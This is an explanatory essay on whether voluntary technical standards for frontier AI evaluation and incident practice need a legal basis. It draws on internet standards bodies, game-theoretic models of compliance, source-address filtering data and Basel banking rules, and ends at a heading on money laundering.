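# Voluntary Technical Standards for Frontier AI Evaluation and Incident Practice, and Whether They Need a Legal Basis

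## What a technical standard is and what a legal basis adds

A technical standard is a documented, agreed way of doing, measuring or describing something, for repeated use. Railway gauge is an example, since trains can run from one line to another only if both have track of the same width. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers are now trying to write standards for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. These standards would cover how to evaluate a model (run a structured test of what it can do or tends to do), what a developer should do after an incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its limits), and which safety practices to follow between evaluation and an incident.

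Most agreements on technical standards for frontier AI are not legally binding. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols across countries. Three weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI, a government body that tests models with their developers' consent, offered to help write best practice that might later inform formal standards, and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It is unclear how far such agreements can go without a law, but much of the internet runs on standards written by the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no power to make anyone use them.

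### What counts as a standard

Under the official definitions, whether a document counts as a standard depends largely on who approved it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, quote the ISO and IEC definition, under which a standard is "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) has a similar test and adds that compliance "is not compulsory". It recognises only three international standards bodies, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. On that reading, neither an IETF protocol nor anything a government AI institute publishes is an international standard, although every web browser depends on several IETF protocols.

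Roberts and Ziosi also report a wider definition from the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, which includes rules that expert bodies set in law or only in practice. Roberts and Ziosi do not use it in their own study because it covers too many kinds of document. The wider definition is more useful for frontier AI because much of the new material comes from institutes and industry groups outside the recognised bodies. In this wider sense, a standards body is any organisation that writes and maintains standards through a set procedure.

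Standards also differ in purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses an existing taxonomy of five purposes: defining terms, managing a process, measuring, testing a product's performance, and making things work together. As of 2024, standards bodies had worked mostly on AI vocabulary and had begun work on management. Standards for measurement and testing, which matter most for judging a frontier model, were less developed.

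Other kinds of document are often called standards too. A principle, for example, states an aim and leaves the means open. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), cites the AI Principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All 38 OECD members, the European Union and nine other countries adhere to them. Because the principles leave the means open, an inspector could not use them to pass or fail a company.

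An independent auditor can check whether an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard. The organisation must show that it can assess and reduce risks and that it documents its data properly. Such checking, whether by test, audit or certification, is called conformity assessment. For ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor mainly examines how the organisation manages AI, not how dangerous a particular model is.

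A company's own policy may be as detailed as a technical standard, but the company can adopt and rewrite it without anyone else's agreement. The frontier safety frameworks that AI developers publish are policies of this kind. Each describes how the developer will handle serious risks from its models.

Political commitments have the opposite weakness because they attract many signatories but contain little detail. In November 2026 Canada, France and several other governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" together with ten AI companies. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and adhere to common technical standards, but those standards still have to be written.

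A voluntary technical standard is one that no law obliges anyone to follow, though it may still carry weight in contracts, purchasing decisions or court. Compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, and the World Trade Organization's guide to the treaty on technical barriers to trade uses this difference to distinguish the two (WTO, 2017). Their text could otherwise be identical. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence, is law, and it will require providers of high-risk systems to run quality and risk management, including after the product is on sale.

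### Who writes them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator in December 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network finished its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026.

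The American member is a centre inside NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI. The extra "S" comes from "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, was overseeing work on the standards for the AI Act in 2024.

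ISO and IEC are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, is the most established forum for formal AI standards, but it is slow and typically revises a standard every five years. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry consortium whose guidance and technical reports often serve as standards without going through a formal standards procedure.

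### Four things a legal basis can supply

A legal basis is the legal rule that lets a body act. People who say that AI standards "need a legal basis" may mean any of four things.

- Power to compel: the body can make somebody do what they would rather not do.
- Permission: the law lifts a bar that would otherwise forbid the act.
- Protection: those who take part are safe from liability, or from having to disclose what they shared. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise specified conduct, is one form of it.
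- Means: money, staff, and legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts and own things in the body's own name.

Lawmakers can grant some of these and withhold the others. Under the European standards regulation, the Commission may, within the competences the EU treaties give it, ask a European standards organisation to draft a standard. The organisation has a month to accept or refuse. If it accepts, the Commission can fund the work, but no company has to follow the resulting standard. The law therefore provides funding and a formal right to ask, but imposes only limited obligations. For instance, national standards bodies must withdraw their own standards that conflict with a new harmonised one (a European standard written at the Commission's request to help apply EU law).

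Suppose two government institutes in different countries want to test together whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. They first choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring method and how much elicitation to do. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or settings to draw out a model's best performance. Making these choices normally requires only funding for the institutes' staff.

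The institutes next need access to the model. If the developer agrees, a contract is enough, and CAISSI's voluntary agreements work this way. If the developer refuses, the institutes need a legal power to compel access. If it agrees but withdraws when the results are unfavorable, they need either that power or a contract that binds the developer to continue.

Suppose the test goes ahead and the first institute wants to send the transcripts to the second. A confidentiality clause may prevent this, but the developer can waive it. Export controls or secrecy law may also cover the transcripts, and only the state that imposed those restrictions can lift them. Competition law raises a similar problem if a rival developer wants to join and compare results, because competitors cannot exempt each other from it.

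The developer also worries that a plaintiff's lawyer might demand the findings in a lawsuit, or that a journalist might request them from the institute under a freedom of information law. A contract can require the institute to keep the findings confidential, but it does not bind a court, which could still order their disclosure. If the findings are unremarkable, the developer may not mind their release, and no protection is needed.

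The test also uses computing power. If the developer hosts everything on its own machines, the institutes need little of their own, but they depend on the company they are testing. If they want their own machines, a public body must have authority to spend the money. If the model turns out to be dangerous and the developer still means to release it, the institutes can complain, perhaps in public if the contract lets them, but they would need legal power to stop the release.

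The same test can therefore require almost no law or all four functions. Much depends on who consents and whether they have the power to remove the obstacle. Consent removes the need for compulsion. It replaces permission only where the prohibition exists to benefit the person consenting, and it replaces protection only against the people who signed.

A testing institute also depends on its staff, and a government decision can take them away however good its methods are. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report, based on an unnamed official, that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The report concerns coordination inside the government, not the centre's methods.

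### The argument for going ahead without law

The case for starting now and legislating later can be put in four steps.

1. Agreeing on a method takes nothing from anyone.
2. Parties who are free to act may therefore agree on a method without anybody's authority.
3. Sharing confidential data or computing power, or punishing a breach, touches private rights or public resources.
4. So only these steps need law.

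It is an attractive argument, and each step is open to doubt.

The choice of test method can put some developers at a disadvantage. If the agreed test measures what a model can do without outside tools, a developer whose model becomes dangerous only when it has tools will do well, and a competitor may not. Governments do not treat the choice as neutral either. One of CAISSI's listed tasks is to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The ICC, which speaks for business, complains that some participants use the drafting of standards to pursue their own policy or trade interests.

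Step 2 depends mostly on the words "free to act". Rival companies are not free to agree on whatever they like. Public bodies often have less freedom than private ones, since an agency may generally do only what its mandate allows. The treaty limits on the Commission's requests are an example. How much these limits matter depends on what goes into the agreement. A competition authority is unlikely to object to a shared glossary, but it might object to a shared rule about when to delay a release.

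Step 3 may prove less than it seems to, even though it looks like the safest of the four, because people can agree to give up their rights. Without any new statute, a developer can share confidential information with testers under contract, and the members of a club can agree in advance to expel anyone who breaks the rules. Contract law may therefore do much of what, according to the argument, requires legislation. It is harder to say whether such contracts would hold up in a serious dispute, when they would matter most.

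The conclusion depends on what "need" means. A step may need law to be lawful or to work, and the first three steps bear only on lawfulness. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Roberts and Ziosi make the milder claim that standards that protect outsiders from harm typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives. Only regulatory incentives are law, so the objection that standards need law to work weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

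### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

A company with no legal duty to follow a standard may still find it expensive to ignore, though how expensive varies a great deal.

Developers can ignore most international AI standards with little consequence. The 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low adoption, with ISO/IEC 42001 as something of an exception. A developer has more to lose when a customer asks for a certificate. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can impose a standard on all their suppliers this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same models and no group of buyers has that much power over the developers. Governments are also large buyers, and the ICC wants them to write standards into their purchasing rules.

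A public promise can also acquire legal weight after it is made. Several leading AI companies have joined the White House in a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which they are to set up internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a supervising board committee. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that publicly promise these things and fail to do them. The agency may never choose to do so.

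Legislators can go further and cite a standard in a statute, which may make following it a duty. The European Union often stops short of that by using a presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows the named standard counts as complying with the law until someone shows otherwise. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method complies. *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), a discussion paper from the environmental advocacy group ECOS, cites the James Elliott case, in which the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them and compliance is formally optional.

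The WTO's distinction between standards and regulations has proved hard to apply. American law let sellers offer tuna without a label, but allowed them to use a "dolphin-safe" label only if the fishing had met certain conditions. Mexico challenged the scheme, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it was mandatory because US law imposed enforceable conditions on anyone who wanted the label. Trujillo (2012), in *The WTO Appellate Body Knocks Down U.S. “Dolphin-Safe” Tuna Labels*, concluded that the ruling blurs the distinction, and that any official act that affects market access and contains enforceable conditions may now count as a technical regulation. The same reasoning could apply if a government created an "independently tested" label for AI models and fixed in law who may use it, even if developers were free to sell without the label. However, the treaty covers products and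 not services, and much AI reaches its users as a service.

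## How internet and engineering standards hold without enforcement

The IETF, founded in 1986, writes the specifications behind internet addressing, routing and much else, but states that it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet". *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for anyone who wants to do it. Alvestrand asked only that people who claim to follow a standard actually do so.

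### From draft to standard

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the procedure that the IETF still follows, with later amendments.

1. Somebody posts an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may write. It has no formal status, and Bradner told vendors never to claim compliance with one. A draft lapses after six months if nobody revises it or moves it forward.
2. A working group, open to anyone who joins its mailing list, takes up the draft and revises it. When the group thinks the text is ready, it sends a recommendation to its area director, who manages that field of work.
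3. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists of the area directors and the IETF chair, reviews the text and announces a "Last Call" for comments from anyone. This lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group.
4. The IESG approves or rejects the draft. An approved draft becomes a Request for Comments (RFC), the series in which all IETF standards appear, and has the status of Proposed Standard.
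5. After at least six months, the IESG may promote it to Internet Standard if it has proved itself in use.

*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace the 1996 text, gives people two months to appeal if they think a working group has ignored them or made a technical mistake. The appeal can go from the group's chair up to the Internet Architecture Board, which makes the final decision on technical merit. These appeals concern the document's content, and the procedure has no step for dealing with a company that ignores the finished standard.

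Some IETF documents describe a protocol as "required", but this means only that a system must implement it to conform, and nobody has to build a conforming system. Bradner's example is the Internet Protocol, which every system using the TCP/IP family of protocols must implement.

### Rough consensus

The IETF does not vote. In a 1992 talk, Dave Clark gave it the motto "We reject: kings, presidents and voting" and said that it believed in "rough consensus and running code" instead. It avoids voting partly because it has no members, so nobody could say which of the more than 7,000 people who take part each year would be entitled to vote.

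*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a working group decides. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. If an objector points to a real technical fault, the group has to deal with it. It may change the design or conclude, after proper discussion, that the drawbacks of a fix outweigh its benefits. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy.

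The number of people on each side matters little. Suppose a hundred people support a new protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group does not have consensus. Resnick also gives the reverse case, in which a handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm over one colleague's objection. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to send messages supporting a different algorithm. They offer no new arguments, so the chair may still find rough consensus for the experts' choice. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for one option or the other, which helps the chair decide where to start the discussion without appearing to hold a vote.

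Resnick was describing an ideal, and he complained that many groups had started counting heads or trading concessions. An older IETF guideline advised that 51% of a group was not rough consensus and that 99% was better than rough. According to IETF minutes (2026), the people revising that guideline agreed in July 2026 to leave the sentence out. One of them, Colin Perkins, noted that even a 99% majority cannot override a valid, unresolved technical objection.

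This way of deciding suits a body that cannot compel anyone. A majority can approve a standard over the objections of the companies that would have to build the product, but those companies can decline to build it. The drawback is that the process relies heavily on the chair's patience and technical judgement.

### Running code

"Running code" is working software that follows the specification. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) sets the current test for promotion to Internet Standard. At least two independent implementations must work together and be widely and successfully used. The specification must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two implementers must have separately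 obtained one.

Requiring two implementations tests how clear a specification is. A single team can fill gaps in the specification with its own assumptions without noticing. If two teams work from it without sharing code and their products still connect, it is probably clear enough for a third team to use.

Most IETF standards never take this test. Housley and colleagues reported that the vast majority stay at Proposed Standard, a level for which Bradner's rules usually require no implementation. Running code therefore matters more as evidence in arguments than as a formal requirement. In one of Resnick's examples, a group chooses a clumsy protocol over an elegant one because its members already have a lot of similar code and fear that an untested design would break connections between products.

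The IETF also publishes Best Current Practice documents, which cover how to operate networks and how the IETF runs itself. AISI has offered to help write best practice for AI developers, which is closer to these documents than to a protocol. Bradner thought practices were poorly suited to a gradual rollout, so the IETF reviews and approves them once and does not promote them later based on use. He warned that they need particular care, because the community reaches consensus on them faster than on standards.

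### W3C, ISO and IEC

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are mostly companies and research organisations, writes standards for web pages. Its working groups draft the standards, and members and the public review them. Under the process in W3C (2020), a group had to show that its specification worked in practice before the Advisory Committee, which represents the members, reviewed the mature text. W3C (2025) moved the committee's review one stage earlier, to the Candidate Recommendation, to save administrative work, but kept the requirements for a final Recommendation.

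W3C is stricter than the IETF about patents. The IETF mainly wants participants to disclose relevant patents early, and leaves the licence terms to the owner. Organisations that join a W3C working group promise to license, royalty-free, any of their patents that are essential to the resulting standard. They can exclude a particular patent if they declare it in time, and W3C gives them an opportunity to do so at the first public draft.

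At ISO and IEC, a committee of experts prepares a draft and the national delegations vote on it. At the main ballot, the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Nobody has to show a working implementation. A company that wants to change the text has to persuade a national delegation, whereas at the IETF an engineer can write to the mailing list.

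The IETF is an activity of the Internet Society, an American non-profit, and a company owned by the society handles its money and contracts. In the January 2026 version of their draft, Salz and Bradner list another legal entity that holds the IETF's intellectual property. W3C has been an American non-profit corporation since 2023. ISO and IEC are associations under Swiss law. These arrangements give the bodies legal personality, but none of the four can fine a company for not using a standard or take its product off the market. Governments sometimes make an ISO standard compulsory, but the power to punish then belongs to the government.

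### Why firms comply anyway

According to Alvestrand, the benefit of a standard is interoperability, which means that products from different makers work together. A simple coordination game shows why this benefit can be enough to sustain a standard without enforcement. Two firms, A and B, each choose file format X or Y. Each firm earns 3 if the formats match and 0 if they do not. In each cell of the table, firm A's earnings come first.

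| | Firm B chooses X | Firm B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A chooses X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Firm A chooses Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the firms choose at random without talking, they match half the time and earn 1.5 each on average. A standards body can raise this to 3 just by publishing "use X", provided each firm expects the other to read it. After that, a firm that switches to Y alone drops from 3 to 0, so neither firm needs a threat to stay with X.

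An agreement of this kind is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties keep it out of self-interest, without a court or regulator. When the others keep the agreement, a party earns K by keeping it too and D by departing from it. The agreement is self-enforcing if K is at least as large as D for every party. In the format game, K is 3 and D is 0, so the condition holds.

When firms deal with each other for years, D has to include the later effects of a breach. A firm that gains an extra 2 today but loses 1 in each of the next five years is worse off for breaching, unless it cares very little about the future. Some agreements that look fragile in a single round can therefore hold in a long relationship.

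The condition covers only a party that leaves on its own. If both firms move to Y together, they still earn 3 each. This makes it possible to replace an old standard, but somebody has to organise the move.

### Where the model runs into trouble

Firms may agree that they need a common format and still fight over which one. For example, firm A might earn 4 and firm B 2 if both use A's format, and the reverse if both use B's. Each firm will push for its own format, but once they settle on A's, B stays with it because it would earn nothing by switching. The contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, two incompatible high-definition video discs, was roughly like this. It ended in 2008 when Toshiba gave up on HD DVD.

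A good standard can still spread slowly. Suppose two firms each gain 3 if both use the old format, 4 if both use a new one, and nothing if their formats differ. If a firm thinks the other will switch with probability q, it expects to gain 4q from switching and 3(1 − q) from staying. Switching is better only if q is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. Two firms that both prefer the new format may therefore stay with the old one for years. The IETF first specified IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol with far more addresses, in 1995. Three decades later, much of the internet still uses the older version, partly because a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep supporting the old protocol to reach those that have not switched.

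Official approval does not guarantee that people will adopt a standard, as the history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) shows. OSI was a family of protocols for connecting computers from any manufacturer, and ISO published its reference model in 1984. Several European governments backed it, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought new network systems. Most users still chose TCP/IP because it already worked, came with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and connected them to a fast-growing network. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

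TCP/IP also had government backing. The US Defense Department paid for much of its development and required computers on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to switch to it on 1 January 1983. The department needed no new statute for this because it ran the network. An organization that owns something others want to use can set the terms of access, a power the IETF lacks.

Standards bodies can also lose control of a standard to the firms that implement it. People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera disliked W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages, so in 2004 they set up their own group. In 2019 W3C agreed to let that group maintain the single authoritative version. Browser makers' decisions had mattered more than W3C's formal approval.

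Even interoperability, the most favourable case for voluntary standards, sometimes needs a law, because compatibility is not always in a dominant firm's interest. Suppose a large firm earns 3 if it connects with a small rival, but 5 if it refuses and the rival's customers switch to it. K is then smaller than D, and the agreement is no longer self-enforcing. In 1999 AOL, which ran the largest instant messaging service in America, repeatedly blocked Microsoft's users from reaching its own. The IETF published an open messaging standard in 2004, yet most large services have remained closed. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 obliges the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals that ask.

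### The ordinary law underneath

Voluntary standards also depend on laws that are not specific to standards. The IETF can publish and revise a text only because its contributors grant it rights under copyright law. W3C's patent promises would mean little if no court would enforce them.

Courts do enforce such promises. Motorola had promised two standards bodies that it would license certain Wi-Fi and video patents on reasonable terms. Microsoft thought Motorola was asking far too much and sued for breach of contract, even though Motorola had not made the promise to Microsoft. A US jury awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2015.

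Trademark law gives some industry groups another way to encourage compliance. The Wi-Fi Alliance owns the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" mark and can refuse it to products that fail its tests, though manufacturers may still sell uncertified devices without it. Competition law also applies to standards bodies, because they bring rivals together.

### What makes the model work

Firms follow internet and engineering standards without enforcement when others can see a breach, when a breach quickly harms the firm that commits it, and when a standard becomes more useful as more firms adopt it.

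Breaches are easy to see because a product that breaks the standard stops working with others. If a company's mail server doesn't follow the email standard, messages fail and someone complains, probably the same day. The IETF's own procedure, written by Bradner, required an annual review of standards that had stalled below the top level, but no software failed when the IESG skipped a review. Housley and colleagues found that the reviews had not taken place and that their absence had caused no apparent harm, so they removed the requirement.

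A company that breaches an internet standard immediately harms itself. If its mail server is faulty, it loses messages and perhaps customers, so it has a reason to fix the fault before anyone threatens it. A firm has no such reason to follow a rule when it bears the burden and others receive the benefit.

A shared standard becomes more valuable to each firm as more firms adopt it. Suppose a firm gains 3 units of benefit for every other firm that uses the same format. The first adopter gains nothing, the second gains 3, and the tenth gains 27. A firm that leaves the group of ten by itself loses all 27, which makes a widely used standard very hard to abandon. A new standard is hard to start for the same reason, because somebody has to bear the cost of going first, as the Defense Department did for TCP/IP.

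## Why safety standards are harder to keep than interoperability standards

A company that breaks an email standard loses its own messages, but a developer that skips a safety test loses nothing that day and may release its model a month sooner. If the model later helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who caused it a negative externality. Firms tend to spend less on safety when others bear part of the loss.

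### The IETF's rule against forged addresses

The IETF has published at least one safety rule of this kind, through the same open procedure as its other documents. Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sending computer fills in that address and can give a false one. An attacker can send requests to thousands of servers using a victim's address, and the servers will reply to the victim. Enough replies will knock the victim offline, and the false address makes the attacker hard to trace.

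Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, described a remedy, which the IETF adopted as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38). A network operator knows which addresses its customers use, so its router can check the source address of each packet a customer sends and drop the packet if the address is outside that customer's range. Ferguson and Senie urged all internet providers to do this. They mentioned one benefit to the provider, easier tracing of attacks that start inside its own network, and warned that the filter could break some special services.

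The filter does not stop forged packets from arriving from other networks. An operator that installs it protects those networks and has to rely on their operators to protect its own.

CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, measures how many operators filter. Volunteers install its Spoofer software, which sends forged packets from the volunteer's network and checks whether they get out. The first two figures below come from *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019), and the last comes from the counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*. All three exclude tests from behind devices that rewrite addresses, such as most home routers, because those devices often block forged packets whether or not the operator filters.

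| Period | Tested networks that let forged packets out, at least in part |
|---|---|
| First week of May 2006 | 20.4% |
| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% |
| Latest year in CAIDA's counts | 26% |

In between, the Internet Society (2013) published an estimate of about 25%. The volunteers and their networks change from year to year, so the differences between these figures may mean little. Still, they provide no evidence that filtering has become more common since 2006.

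Other methods give much worse results. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, combined volunteers' tests with remote scans. In January 2026 it found no outbound filtering in 85.8% of the 2,648 networks measured using IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol. The true share without filtering is probably lower, because one of the scanning methods can detect only networks that don't filter.

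Incentives explain only part of the problem. Filtering incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside an operator's own network protects that operator, yet Luckie and colleagues found this less common than outbound filtering. Of the IPv4 networks they tested, 67.0% let in at least some of these packets. *Source Address Validation* (2023) suggests that large attacks drew attention to outbound filtering while operators overlooked inbound filtering. Some operators also lack the time or knowledge to maintain filters, and others wrongly believe they already have them.

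The way operators respond to warnings fits the incentive account better. Between 2016 and 2018, the Spoofer team sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the outbound test, with no measurable effect. In April 2018 it began posting monthly lists of the failing networks to operators' mailing lists, and the number of fixes it detected rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5. For inbound filtering, where the operator is itself at risk, private emails seem to have helped. After the team stopped sending those emails, fixes fell to one a month, although they picked up again a few months later for no reason the team could identify.

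Most of the problem remained after it was publicized. By August 2019, Luckie and colleagues had detected outbound fixes in 352 blocks of IPv4 addresses but had no evidence of a fix in 4,480 others.

The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary promises change what operators do. Operators can join MANRS, a voluntary scheme for good routing practice that includes source address filtering. Luckie and colleagues found that members were no more likely to filter than non-members. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 data, 37.5% of member networks filtered outbound traffic consistently, compared with 10.1% of non-member networks. This gap may exist because careful operators are more willing to join.

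### A game with a temptation

In the file-format game, neither firm could gain by dropping the standard while the other kept it. The payoffs can be different for a safety rule. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to follow a costly rule, such as delaying a release until outside testers have finished. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B follows the rule | B breaks the rule |
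|---|---|---|
| A follows the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the rule | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B follows the rule, firm A gets a payoff of 5 by breaking it and 3 by following it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by following it alone. A therefore does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both followed it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a standard does not solve it, because both firms already know the rule.

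Repetition can help. Suppose the developers play a round each time they release new models. In each round, a firm gets R = 3 if both comply, T = 5 if it alone breaks the rule, P = 1 if both break it, and S = 0 if it alone complies. If one firm breaks the rule, the other notices with probability q. Once it notices, both break the rule in every later round. Each firm gives a round d times the weight of the round before, where d is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a firm that cares a lot about the future.

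A firm that is thinking of breaking the rule once can then compare its gain with its expected loss.

1. It gains T − R, or 2, in the current round.
2. If the other firm notices, it loses R − P, also 2, in every later round.
3. The later rounds have a combined weight of d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d).
4. The expected loss is therefore q(R − P) × d/(1 − d).

Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives:

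(R − P)·d·q ≥ (T − R)·(1 − d)

At d = 0.8, the later rounds have a combined weight of 4, so the expected loss is 8q. Complying is the better choice if q is at least 0.25. At d = 0.6, their weight is 1.5, so q has to be at least 0.67. If d is below 0.5, complying is the worse choice even if detection is certain.

In the formula, detection and punishment are partial substitutes. If d is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the expected loss is 1.2, which is 0.8 too little to deter a breach. A regulator could close the gap with a fine of 2, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An auditor could close it without a fine by raising the chance of detection to 0.67. Fining an unwilling company usually requires a law, but a developer can agree to an audit by contract. Audits and disclosure can therefore provide some of the deterrence that people expect from punishment.

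They can do this only if detection has consequences. Anyone connected to a network can run the Spoofer test, so operators that ignore BCP 38 are fairly easy to find. But other operators do not remove their own filters in response, so the offender still benefits from those filters and suffers only some embarrassment.

The threat in the game is also poorly suited to safety standards. Each firm punishes the other's breach by giving up its own safety measures, which leaves both worse off and may endanger the public. After a breach, the firms may therefore prefer to forgive and start again, and if each expects to be forgiven, the threat deters neither. A milder penalty, such as excluding the offender from a group that shares security information, is easier to carry out but hurts the offender less.

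Companies may also refuse to disclose whether they comply with a standard. In 2012 a group convened by the US Federal Communications Commission wrote a voluntary code for how internet providers should deal with botnets (networks of hijacked computers). According to Luckie and colleagues, the commission asked providers to state publicly whether they would comply, and the providers refused. As a result, nobody could tell whether the code had worked.

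### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players. If there were twenty firms, each could reasonably doubt that the other nineteen would abandon a useful rule because of its own small breach. New entrants are even harder to deter, because they have no record of cooperation to lose. A start-up that never joined the agreement can use the time it saves to catch up, and the members then have to decide whether to keep spending that time themselves.

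The game also assumes there is always another round. If a breach causes irreversible harm, the others may have no chance to respond, or their response may no longer matter. A firm might also hope that one breach will give it such a decisive lead that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Raising T, the payoff from breaking the rule alone, captures part of this effect. With d at 0.8 and the other payoffs unchanged, raising T from 5 to 9 raises the required q from 0.25 to 0.75. If T is above 11, even certain detection does not deter a breach.

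Finally, the table records only what happens to the two developers. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the firms may be at least as well off when both break the rule as when both follow it. R is then no larger than P, the left side of the formula is zero or less, and no amount of auditing makes compliance worthwhile for them. Repetition helps firms keep a rule only if they already want everyone to follow it.

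Three well-known bodies write safety rules for banking, nuclear power and the prevention of money laundering. They have no legal power to enforce these rules, but each has found some way to ensure that a breach has serious consequences.

### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Banks often want to hold less of it because they consider it an expensive way to fund lending. But if a large bank fails, depositors, other banks and taxpayers may suffer. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for capital and other protections.

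The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The committee decides by consensus, and its members promise to put the standards into their own countries' rules by an agreed date and to let other members review the result. The agreement between countries is voluntary, but once a country has written the standards into its rules, its banks have to comply as they would with any other domestic regulation.

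Countries have implemented that agreement slowly and unevenly. The final part of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2025 the new rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, and the rules on market risk in nearly 40%. The United States was among those behind schedule. Its regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. In May, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that these proposals set no deadline.

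Peer review is useful for checking whether a country's rules match the standard, but it adds little when the breach is a missed deadline that everyone can see. In December 2025 the Basel Committee judged Britain "largely compliant" with two of its standards, on stable funding and large exposures. That is one notch below the top grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The committee can publish a poor grade but cannot fine anyone for it.

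One country's delay can also encourage another's. Britain postponed its version of the final rules until January 2027, partly to wait until American plans were clearer, according to an article on JD Supra. Banks in the two countries compete, so this is a mild form of the breakdown in the game.

Most members have adopted the rules anyway. Bank supervisors have their own reasons to want safe banks, and a supervisor can restrict a foreign bank if it distrusts the rules in the bank's home country. Both incentives depend on national law. The committee's success shows that states can agree on a safety standard without a treaty, but it is little evidence of whether banks would have followed that standard by choice.

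### Money laundering and FATF's lists

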